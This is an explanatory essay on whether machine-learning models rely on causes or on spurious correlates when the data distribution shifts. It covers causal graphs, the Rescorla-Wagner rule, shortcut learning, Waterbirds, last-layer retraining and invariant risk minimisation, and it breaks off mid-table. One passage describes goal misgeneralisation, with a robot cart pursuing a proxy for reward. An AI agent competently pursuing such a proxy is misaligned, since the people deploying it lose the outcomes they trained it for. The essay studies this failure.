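# Whether learned models track causes or correlates when the data distribution changes

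## Causes, correlates and what a change of distribution reveals

To build a machine-learning model, an engineer chooses a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and runs a training procedure that alters them until the function's outputs fit a body of data. The procedure doesn't need information about why two things occur together, and the data often contain none. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers in a European country predict its birth rate reasonably well. A model trained on such figures would wrongly forecast more births if somebody brought in more storks.

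A cause and its correlates, the other things that vary with it, usually appear together in the data, so a model can predict well by relying on either. While they stay together, nobody can tell from the model's score which one it relies on. For many purposes that is fine, but the difference matters when the model is used where the correlation is weaker or reversed, or when people use its predictions to decide what to change. There are two competing kinds of explanation for what happens then. On a covariational account, the learner weights each feature (any property of the input it can use) by how that feature co-occurs with the outcome, without representing what causes what. On a causal account, the learner has captured part of the process that generates the data, and its predictions still hold after any change that leaves that part alone.

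### A model trained in a sunny town

In a hypothetical town, 80% of days are sunny. Sun makes people more likely to wear shorts and to buy ice cream, but wearing shorts has no effect on buying ice cream. A resident wears shorts with probability 0.8 on a sunny day and 0.1 on any other day, and buys ice cream with probability 0.6 on a sunny day and 0.1 on any other day. Given the weather, the two choices are independent.

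Suppose we train a model to predict ice cream from clothing alone. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's parameters to lower a chosen measure of error, averaged over the training examples. With squared error and plenty of data, the best prediction for each type of clothing is the frequency of ice cream on days with that clothing. Sunny days with shorts make up 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of all days, and days with shorts but no sun make up 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so 97% of shorts days are sunny. The probability of ice cream given shorts is therefore 0.97 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.58. Without shorts it is about 0.34. A model that outputs these two numbers predicts ice cream as well as clothing allows.

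Suppose the model is used in a grey town where people behave the same way but only 10% of days are sunny. Fewer than half of the shorts days there are sunny, and the probability of ice cream given shorts falls to about 0.34. Averaged over all days, the model predicts ice cream with probability 0.38, while residents buy it on 15% of days. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Statistical learning theory guarantees that suitable methods approach the lowest achievable error, but only if the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds once the distribution changes.

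More data from the sunny town would not help, because the correct estimate there is 0.58. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two towns does not help much either, because it gives an estimate of 0.53 for shorts days, which is wrong in both towns. A model that cannot tell which town it is in cannot do better from clothing.

Now suppose the model is also given the weather. In both towns, the probability of ice cream is 0.6 with sun and 0.1 without, and once the weather is known, clothing adds no further information. Researchers call each setting with its own distribution an environment, and they call a predictive relation invariant if it stays the same across environments. Sun is then a core feature, meaning that its relation to the right answer holds in every setting of interest. Shorts are a spurious feature, which predicts the answer in training but stops doing so elsewhere. A cause is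 safer to rely on than a correlate because fewer kinds of change disturb its relation to the outcome, but whether that relation holds still depends on which settings are of interest. If the ice-cream shop closes, for example, sun stops predicting ice cream even though it was a cause.

### Seeing shorts and putting them on

Suppose the mayor of the sunny town notices that people in shorts buy more ice cream and orders everyone to wear shorts every day. Ice cream sales do not change. The forecast of 0.58 applied to days when people chose to wear shorts, mostly because of the sun. Under the order, people wear shorts whatever the weather, so shorts no longer indicate a sunny day.

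The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) sets out the standard way to write this down. A causal model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those that it directly influences, and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. Here the arrows run from sun to shorts and from sun to ice cream, and the probability of any combination is a product of three factors:

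P(sun) × P(shorts | sun) × P(ice cream | sun)

Intervening on a variable means setting it in a way that overrides its usual causes without otherwise interfering with the system. In a randomised drug trial, a coin flip is meant to determine who takes the drug, in place of influences such as education and insurance. The notation do(shorts) means that the variable "shorts" is set by intervention. To compute the effect, we remove the factor for that variable, P(shorts | sun), and keep the others, which leaves P(sun) × P(ice cream | sun). Summing this over sunny and other days gives the ordinary rate of ice cream.

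| | Sunny town | Grey town |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with sun | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Ice cream, given that shorts are seen | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Ice cream, given no shorts | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Ice cream, under do(shorts) | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Ice cream, given sun | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The same approach describes the move between towns, where the climate changed one factor, P(sun), and left the other two unchanged. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, call this kind of change a soft intervention, meaning that it replaces a variable's probabilities instead of forcing the variable to take a single value. They also note that some shifts are not naturally described this way, such as a change in how cases are selected for the data.

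The difference between observing a variable and setting it matters most to someone who has to act, because a predictor that is accurate on observed data can lead to the wrong decision. In the encyclopedia's example, Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel, and it causes her both to eat bananas and to get migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on days when she does not. If she values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20, these probabilities give an expected value of about −12 with a banana and −2.4 without, which favors abstaining. But deciding to eat a banana does not give her a deficiency. Under an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way, so the expected value is −4.2 with a banana and −5.2 without, and she should eat it.

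### Learning from co-occurrence

Psychologists were arguing about covariation and cause well before machine learning took up the subject. Their basic measure is contingency, written ΔP, which Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, defines as the probability of the effect when a cue is present minus its probability when the cue is absent:

ΔP = P(effect | cue) − P(effect | no cue)

For shorts and ice cream, ΔP is about 0.25 in the sunny town and 0.22 in the grey one, although the causal effect is zero in both. ΔP comes entirely from the sun. It equals how much more often the sun is out on shorts days than on other days (0.97 − 0.47 in the sunny town) times how much sun raises the probability of ice cream (0.5). Cheng derives a general equation with a term of this form. An alternative cause that occurs more often alongside the candidate raises ΔP, even if the candidate does nothing.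 In her example, breast-feeding mothers are absent-minded more often than other mothers of infants, but they may also sleep less, and lack of sleep could produce the whole difference.

ΔP describes a finished set of data. The best-known account of how a learner might get there one case at a time is the rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 for animal conditioning:

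ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between one cue and the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V after a single trial. λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, α is the salience of the cue, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The learner thus corrects its total prediction by a fraction of the error and spreads the correction over the cues present, leaving absent cues unchanged.

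Suppose such a learner has three cues: sun, shorts, and the day itself, which is always present and accounts for the background rate. Every strength starts at zero, and αβ is 0.1. On a day with sun, shorts and ice cream, the prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so each cue gains 0.1. On a second such day, the prediction is 0.3 and the error is 0.7, so each cue rises to 0.17. On a third day, with shorts but neither sun nor ice cream, the prediction is 0.34 and the error is −0.34, so the strengths of shorts and of the day drop to 0.136. The strength of sun stays at 0.17 because sun was absent. Over many days, with small steps, the strengths settle around 0.1 for the day, 0.5 for sun and 0 for shorts.

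So a purely covariational learner ends up giving shorts no credit, which agrees with a causal analysis. Cheng shows that, with constant learning rates and in designs that meet certain conditions, the Rescorla-Wagner rule converges on the contrast for each cue with the other cues held fixed. The town example meets these conditions because shorts make no difference to ice cream whether or not the sun is out. The result matters beyond psychology because the Rescorla-Wagner rule is equivalent to the least-mean-squares rule of engineering, which is ERM with squared error for a linear model, one example at a time.

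The covariational and causal accounts therefore give the same forecast in many situations, and an experiment can distinguish them only in the others. If the learner never sees the sun, shorts keep their weight of 0.25. An unreliable indicator of the sun is nearly as harmful. Suppose the learner sees a weather report that is right nine days in ten instead of the sky. In the sunny town, when the report is for no sun, people in shorts buy ice cream with probability 0.49 and people without shorts with probability 0.14, because shorts are evidence that the report is wrong. ERM will use that evidence, and should as long as the model stays in the sunny town. In the grey town, people in shorts buy ice cream with probability only 0.14 when the report is for no sun. Neural networks rarely receive causes as clean inputs, so their usual situation is probably closer to this one than to the case where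 the learner sees the sky directly.

Even with better observation, the rule cannot represent separately whether a cue predicts an outcome and whether it causes that outcome, because it keeps only one number per cue. If the task is reversed so that ice cream is the cue for sun, ΔP is 0.32 in the sunny town, and the rule builds up a positive strength even though ice cream does not cause sun. Cheng notes that the rule cannot account for people who know both that dinner covaries with sunset and that neither causes the other.

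### When the data leave the question open

Suppose the residents wore shorts on every sunny day and on no other. Sun and shorts would then always occur together in the data, so any pair of strengths that sums to 0.5 would fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. The separate contributions of sun and shorts are not identifiable here, so a learner built to look for causes has no more evidence for separating them than one that counts co-occurrences.

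Which solution a learner reaches depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some of the solutions that fit the data over others. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, started from zero, divides the 0.5 between sun and shorts in proportion to their salience. If they are equally salient, each gets 0.25, and the learner will predict 0.35 on the first sunless day that someone wears shorts, when the true figure is 0.10. If shorts are four times as salient as sun, they get 0.40 and the prediction is 0.50, a difference that the training data would not have revealed.

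Neural networks can favour a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data from two hidden features, a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut whose predictivity and availability they could vary. When both features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input, networks still relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. In a test with images, a standard image network had to classify scenes from the colours of a circle and a square, and it favoured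 the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive.

These results are evidence against any account based on co-occurrence alone. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can represent availability through its parameter α, but when cues vary separately, α affects only how fast the associative strengths change, not their final values. The networks of Hermann and colleagues, however, kept their bias after training on data that separated the features. Linear models showed relatively little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and more depth increased it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the label, so the two influences are hard to separate outside a designed experiment.

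Coincident features are the most obvious obstacle to identifying causes. Another is an effect that is always present, because no comparison can then show what else would have produced it. Cheng recalls an allergy test in which a doctor scratched a grid on her back and put a different food on each scratch. Hives came up at every spot because she was allergic to the scratches themselves. Hives were as likely without food as with it, so ΔP was zero for every item, but the doctor rightly did not conclude that the foods were harmless.

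Observation can also leave the direction of the arrows undetermined. Suppose sun and shorts vary separately again, and an observer records both, along with ice cream, for ever. The only independence in the data is that shorts and ice cream are unrelated once the weather is fixed. A graph in which shorts bring out the sun and the sun sells ice cream implies the same independence, and with suitable probabilities it reproduces the sunny town's records exactly. Yet under that graph the mayor's order would work, and ice cream under do(shorts) would be 0.58 instead of 0.50. For discrete variables like these, and with no assumptions about the form of the influences, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that observation can narrow the graph down only to a class that shares the same independences. Interventions can identify the whole graph, and they always suffice to do so if there are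 no hidden common causes.

People rule out the absurd graph at once because they know about weather. A learner without that knowledge could get some help from the second town. If sun causes shorts, only one factor differs between the towns, P(sun). If shorts cause sun, two differ: the frequency of shorts, which drops from 0.66 to 0.17, and the probability of sun given shorts, which drops from 0.97 to 0.47. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives a reason to favour the first explanation, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the way each variable depends on its causes neither informs nor influences the other mechanisms, so one can change while the rest stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore hypothesise that shifts tend to change few mechanisms at a time. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it is an inductive bias that the data do not supply.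 Researchers still disagree about how far a model can get with recorded data and no interventions of its own.

### Three questions inside one phrase

The claim that a model "tracks the cause" can mean that its behaviour follows the cause when the correlation no longer holds, that it represents the cause internally, or that it can predict the effects of interventions. Evidence for one of these does not settle the others.

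Behaviour is the easiest to test, by running the model on data from the grey town, or on people wearing shorts on a dull day, and looking at its outputs. Testing representation requires looking inside the network, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a variable off the network's internal activity. A probe might recover the weather almost perfectly from a network whose predictions depend on shorts, because a network can contain information it does not use. Conversely, a table with two entries, 0.6 for sun and 0.1 for no sun, behaves correctly in both towns but contains nothing about shorts, so it cannot be used to predict how many people would wear them if the sky cleared.

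Language models complicate the matter further because they can be asked about interventions directly. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2024 a thousand lists of 20 to 100 patients, who recovered at the same rate with and without a treatment. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (none) to 100 (total). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-Mini never answered 0, and Gemini did so only about a fifth of the time.

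Covariational learning does not explain these ratings, because ΔP was zero in every list and a model that computed it would have given the right answer. A tendency to avoid extreme values on a numerical scale may explain part of the result, as Carro and colleagues note, and they did not prompt the models to reason step by step before answering. The result is therefore weak evidence about current systems. It does illustrate that a model's verbal judgement about a treatment is a separate behaviour, which need not match either the statistics the model was given or the features it relies on in other tasks.

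The three questions are partly related, though. Richens and Everitt prove, under stated assumptions, that if an agent adapts well to a large enough set of shifts, one can recover a causal model of its environment from its choices. This connects behaviour to the prediction of interventions. The proof does not establish what follows from good behaviour under the few shifts in an ordinary experiment.

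### From predictions to goals

So far the model has only made forecasts. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent whose training reward was correct competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting.

A robot ice-cream cart might train in a sunny town, earning a reward for each sale. Going where people wear shorts works well there, and so does going where the sun is out. Then its owner sends it out in winter. It drives across town without trouble, parks outside an indoor sports hall full of people in shorts, and sells almost nothing. The reward was right and the driving was skilful, but the cart had learned to seek a proxy, something that accompanied sales in training but may not accompany them elsewhere.

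A covariational account predicts that an agent will pursue the features that accompanied reward, each in proportion to how regularly it did so and how salient it was. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) presents a model of this kind inspired by the Rescorla-Wagner tradition, and in its maze experiments salient features drove what agents pursued in new surroundings. A causal account predicts that an agent that has learned what causes sales will leave the sports hall alone, and that agents will pursue a proxy only where training never separated it from the actual cause.

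Agents can confuse causes with correlates even though every action is an intervention, because an action only sets the variables it reaches. The cart chooses where to park but not what people wear, so it learns little about shorts without sun from a thousand trips through a sunny park. If shorts and sun had coincided on every trip, the covariational and causal accounts would both allow for the failure at the sports hall, and observing it would not favour either. The accounts make different predictions when a few training trips separate shorts from sun. On the covariational account, the influence of shorts should weaken gradually as such trips accumulate. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, more conspicuous shorts would have a stronger influence at first but also lose it faster, because a higher α speeds up change in both directions. If the cart has a causal model, a few such trips could be enough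 to correct the error, and the correction should carry over to changes the cart has never met, such as an order from the mayor that everyone wear shorts.

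## A bird classifier that relies on the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. An image classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest. In the other 5% of images, the bird (the core feature) and the background (the spurious feature) disagree, which gives the classifier a little evidence for separating the two. The smallest of the four resulting groups contains 56 waterbirds on land, according to both the original paper and *ExMap* (2024), which lists all four group sizes.

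| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Average accuracy would barely reflect those errors, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, which amounts to a soft intervention on the background.

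Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, by ERM. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had apparently memorised many of the exceptions without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found similar failures that average accuracy obscures in other widely used benchmarks. *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations* reports coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted test data, on which models with better accuracy before the shift did worse after it.

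### Taking the background away

A network that fails on gulls in a forest may lack the information that distinguishes gulls, or may have it but give it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested which explanation is correct. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained copies of it on versions of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were correlated to different degrees. They then tested each copy on ordinary composites and on the same birds against plain grey.

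| Training images | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With backgrounds present, accuracy drops steeply as the correlation rises. At 100% correlation, accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the background must be leading the network to the wrong answer. Without backgrounds, all the networks recognise the birds about equally well. The network in the last row had never seen a correlated background, but its accuracy also fell, to 75.2%, when backgrounds appeared, so unfamiliar scenery can cause errors by itself. The comparison among the first three networks, which all trained with scenery, is therefore better evidence of a learned correlation.

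Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy fell in almost the same way, from 93.2% to 77.4% to 36.1%, and with the birds removed it stayed near 93%. So these networks have no particular bias toward backgrounds, and they relied substantially on both features when bird and background always coincided.

### Why retraining one layer is enough

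The final layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the class with the highest score wins. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared the scores for whole images with those for birds alone and backgrounds alone, they found that the two contributions roughly add:

logit(whole image) ≈ logit(bird alone) + logit

Suppose a gull adds 3 points in favour of "waterbird" whatever the background, and a bamboo forest adds 4 points against. The network then classifies the gull correctly by 3 points on a grey background, but misclassifies it by 1 point in front of the forest.

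Each logit is a weighted sum of features computed by the earlier layers. If some of those features respond mainly to the bird and others mainly to the background, new weights can reduce the background's influence without changing the rest of the network. Kirichenko and colleagues found such weights by replacing the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from all four groups. The background doesn't predict the label in that set, so using it doesn't improve the fit. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% achieved by group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains the whole network to minimise the error on its worst group. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background does help on typical images.

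The network must have contained information about birds before retraining on the balanced images, because a whole network trained from scratch on those images reached only 35.6%. Much of that information came from ImageNet. A new last layer on top of a network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7%, and without ImageNet the full procedure reached only 53.9%. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that training on correlated data produces core features. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images, provides better evidence. Its label is hair colour and its spurious feature is gender. On CelebA, a network without any pretraining went from 39.8% to 85.0% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer.

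Retraining only the last layer does not remove every bias. On images whose shape suggests one object and texture another, a network trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81%.

### Dominoes

The Dominoes images give a cleaner test because the networks start from random weights. Each image stacks two pictures. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom picture determines the label and is harder to classify. It shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

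When the top half matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three kinds of bottom half. The networks classified images by the top digit whenever the halves disagreed. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the internal features of these networks, again with balanced data, to see whether it could decode the bottom half. Decoding reached 99% worst-group accuracy for the 7s and 9s and also worked well for clothes, but it largely failed for cars and trucks.

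A control experiment weakens the evidence from these successes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks on the top halves alone, then used those networks' features to decode bottom halves they had never seen. Accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles, where guessing gives 50%. Features that separate 0 from 1 can evidently also separate a coat from a dress. Under perfect correlation, only the 7s and 9s were clearly easier to decode than in the control, so it is clear only for them that the network learned something about the core feature from training on the pairs.

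Decoding was much more accurate when the top half was wrong in just 1% of training images. It came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom halves alone, even for cars and trucks.

### Why the easier feature wins

Kirichenko and colleagues took the Dominoes design from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which used it to study the tendency of standard training to favor simple solutions. That paper defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. One piece, a single threshold, is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of all negative ones. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

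They trained networks on data containing both kinds of feature and then shuffled one kind at a time across the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had almost no effect. The networks still relied on the simple feature when it was right at most 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right. As in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, a feature's predictive power alone did not determine how much the networks relied on it. These tests measure only the output, so they are compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that a network can contain information about a feature that it doesn't use in its predictions.

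Learning an easy feature can slow the learning of a harder one, an effect called gradient starvation. Training adjusts the weights in response to each example, and with the usual classification loss, the size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer. Suppose 95 of 100 training images have a background that matches the bird. At the start, the network gives each wrong answer a probability of 0.5, so the total push towards using the bird is 100 × 0.5 = 50. Once the network has learned the background and is 95% confident in it, the matching images contribute 0.05 each and the five exceptions contribute 0.95 each. The total push is then 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5, which is 19% of its original size.

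*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the general factor, 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the share of examples in which the features agree. The factor is 4% when they agree in 99% of examples and zero when they always agree. The mechanism resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which cues also compete to reduce a shared error. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), shifting the data points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes made a network ignore a second useful feature altogether. The network still ignored it after longer training, and with other optimisers and several kinds of regularisation.

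A weaker training signal for the core feature slows learning but doesn't necessarily stop it. The small networks of Qiu and colleagues eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at 99% correlation, when given an unlimited supply of fresh examples. If the dataset is fixed, a network may memorise examples before it learns the core feature. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a classifier fitting the majority with the shortcut and then overfitting the few remaining examples. This would explain the perfect training score and poor test score on waterbirds in forests.

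Qiu and colleagues also examined which neurons represent the core and spurious features. In their artificial tasks, the label depended on one set of binary inputs and the spurious feature on another. The neurons split into two groups, one for each set, and the spurious group kept its weights after the network had learned the core feature if the correlation was strong. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious group. Their evidence for image networks is less direct. They fitted one last layer to each feature and found that few neurons had large weights in both.

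A network's features can also contain spurious information without harming its accuracy. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network to classify shapes whose position indicated the correct class in about 60% of training images. Training on these images improved the network's accuracy on a test set without the correlation, but its internal features still partly grouped images by position.

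### When the core feature is the noisier one

Waterbirds is a favourable case because its labels follow the bird exactly. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) show what happens when they do not. They distinguish core noise, the randomness in the label once the core feature is known, from spurious noise, the randomness in the spurious feature once the label is known. In their linear model, the training error is lowest when the core feature gets the share

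α = (spurious noise) / (core noise + spurious noise)

of the weight, with both noises measured as variances. If the core noise is a quarter of the spurious noise, α is 0.8. If the proportions are reversed, it is 0.2.

Last-layer retraining can scale a small core component back up, but it also scales up whatever is mixed with it. Ye and colleagues prove that retraining comes close to the lowest possible error when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise, but that its error can be far higher when the core noise is much larger. When they trained pretrained networks on Dominoes under the second condition, last-layer retraining worked worse on the resulting features than on the original pretrained ones. Careless labelling could produce this condition. If annotators misidentified 10% of the birds but the scenery matched their labels 95% of the time, the scenery would predict the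 labels better than the birds would.

### Predicting the winner

Simplicity and noise explain why one feature tends to beat another, but they are hard to measure outside artificial data. A more direct approach is to stage many contests and rate the contestants. An experimenter trains a classifier to separate, say, Spanish code from English prose, and then tests it on Spanish prose and English code. The result is the classifier's average log-odds in favour of one feature over the other on these conflicting texts. Feature strength is a number s for each feature, chosen so that differences in strength match the results as closely as possible:

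result of A against B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings work in the same way. One experiment used 37 text features and a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Strengths fitted to the other pairs of features predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92% of the time for fine-tuning (further training of the whole model) and 96% of the time for probes. Language was among the strongest features and beat code. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest.

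For probes, a feature's strength roughly matched how far it moves the model's average internal activity. Fine-tuning followed that measure less closely. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but barely moved the probe. How much counterexamples helped depended on their number rather than their fraction of the data, which would not be expected if the learner tracked only rates of co-occurrence. The strength rating is also incomplete, since reversing which values go together sometimes changed which feature won. An AI system carried out most of these experiments and nobody reviewed its code in detail, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

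Two other papers on language models report similar results but don't give such a ranking. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* reports that models learn to associate sentence structure with subject area, and that this association can override the meaning of a prompt. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares correlations of 10% and 90% in the training data and finds that the stronger one often, though not always, reduces performance.

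### Large pretrained models

Training on hundreds of millions of captioned images, which probably include many gulls on land, does not guarantee similar accuracy across groups. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested two models trained at this scale, CLIP and SigLIP 2, on Waterbirds without further training. CLIP averaged 74.5% accuracy and SigLIP 2 averaged 72.4%, but both scored about 51% on their worst group. The background may not explain the whole gap, since accuracy also falls when a model confuses similar classes, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out.

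Zaazou and Thomas also found additivity in the internal features of these models. The vector for a whole scene pointed in nearly the same direction as the sum of the vectors for object and background, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 for SigLIP 2 and 0.8 for CLIP. They used this to remove the background. First they averaged the vectors of one object over many random scenes, so that the background's contribution became constant. Then they trained the model to produce that average for the object in any scene. A classifier then trained on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were perfectly correlated exceeded 90% accuracy in the worst group. Pasting objects onto random scenes intervenes on the background, which supplies information that the correlated data lack.

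Making models larger does not seem to help much by itself. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object are misleading. The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% there, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, although differences in architecture may explain part of that gap.

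A model can therefore represent the core feature but not use it to classify. On Waterbirds, the last layer's weights follow co-occurrence, as a covariational account predicts, even though the earlier layers carry enough information for the right answer. These results also do not suggest that the network represents the bird as the cause of the label. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, making the bird the misleading feature, the network relied on it in the same way. The people who balanced the data decided which feature the model should keep.

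## Coloured digits and training for invariance

If nobody has balanced the data, a learner needs other evidence of which feature is misleading. One proposal is to collect data in several environments, mark each example with its environment, and train the learner to keep only the relations that hold in all of them.

### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. The method relies on the fact that, in a causal model, the distribution of a target given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on the other variables, including those causes. This requires that no environment changes how the target responds to its causes. The basic version of the method also requires that no hidden variable influences both the target and its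 causes. If a direct cause is missing, or an indirect cause replaces it, the relation can vary between environments.

The method tests every subset of the available variables. A subset passes if the target depends on it in the same way in every environment, allowing for sampling error. The method then returns the variables that all the passing subsets share. For ice cream in the sunny and grey towns, there are four subsets to test:

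| Predictors | Ice cream, sunny town | Ice cream, grey town | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.15 | No |
| Shorts | 0.58 with, 0.34 without | 0.34 with, 0.11 without | No |
| Sun | 0.60 with, 0.10 without | 0.60 with, 0.10 without | Yes |
| Sun and shorts | 0.60 with sun, 0.10 without | 0.60 with sun, 0.10 without | Yes |

Both passing subsets contain sun and only one contains shorts, so the method returns sun. With data from the sunny town alone, every subset would pass, including the empty one, so the method would return nothing. By design, if the assumptions hold and each test has a 5% error rate, the method returns a variable that is not a cause at most 5% of the time, however similar the environments are. Peters and colleagues also prove that it can find all the direct causes in linear models with Gaussian noise if, for example, the environments include a separate intervention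 on each variable other than the target. For some graphs, one intervention on the right variable is enough.

The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so the method suits a table with a few columns better than an image. A small image of 14 × 14 pixels in two colours has 392 inputs, and single pixels are not plausible causes.

### The objective of invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, let a network construct its own variables. They divide the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses Φ and w to

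minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower Rₑ than w

Rₑ is the average error in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. The first line alone is ERM, with equal weight on each environment. The second line is the invariance condition, which holds if the same classifier, given these features, is the best one in every environment. If the features include one whose reliability varies between environments, the best classifier will vary too.

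Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The slope is the rate at which the error in environment e would change if all the outputs were scaled up slightly. A slope of zero means that the outputs have the right overall strength for that environment. Otherwise the model is too confident or not confident enough there, and the objective adds a penalty, weighted by λ. At λ = 0, only ERM remains.

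IRM requires a record of where each example came from, which datasets often leave out. Arjovsky and colleagues give MNIST as an example, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose makers shuffled together samples from different writers. Shuffling makes the training and test images more alike, but it discards evidence about which patterns are stable across writers.

### Coloured MNIST

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task from MNIST in which the unreliable feature predicts the label better during training than the reliable one. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 25%. Each digit is red or green, and its colour matches the final label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. The digit's shape predicts the final label correctly 75% of the time in both training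 and test.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
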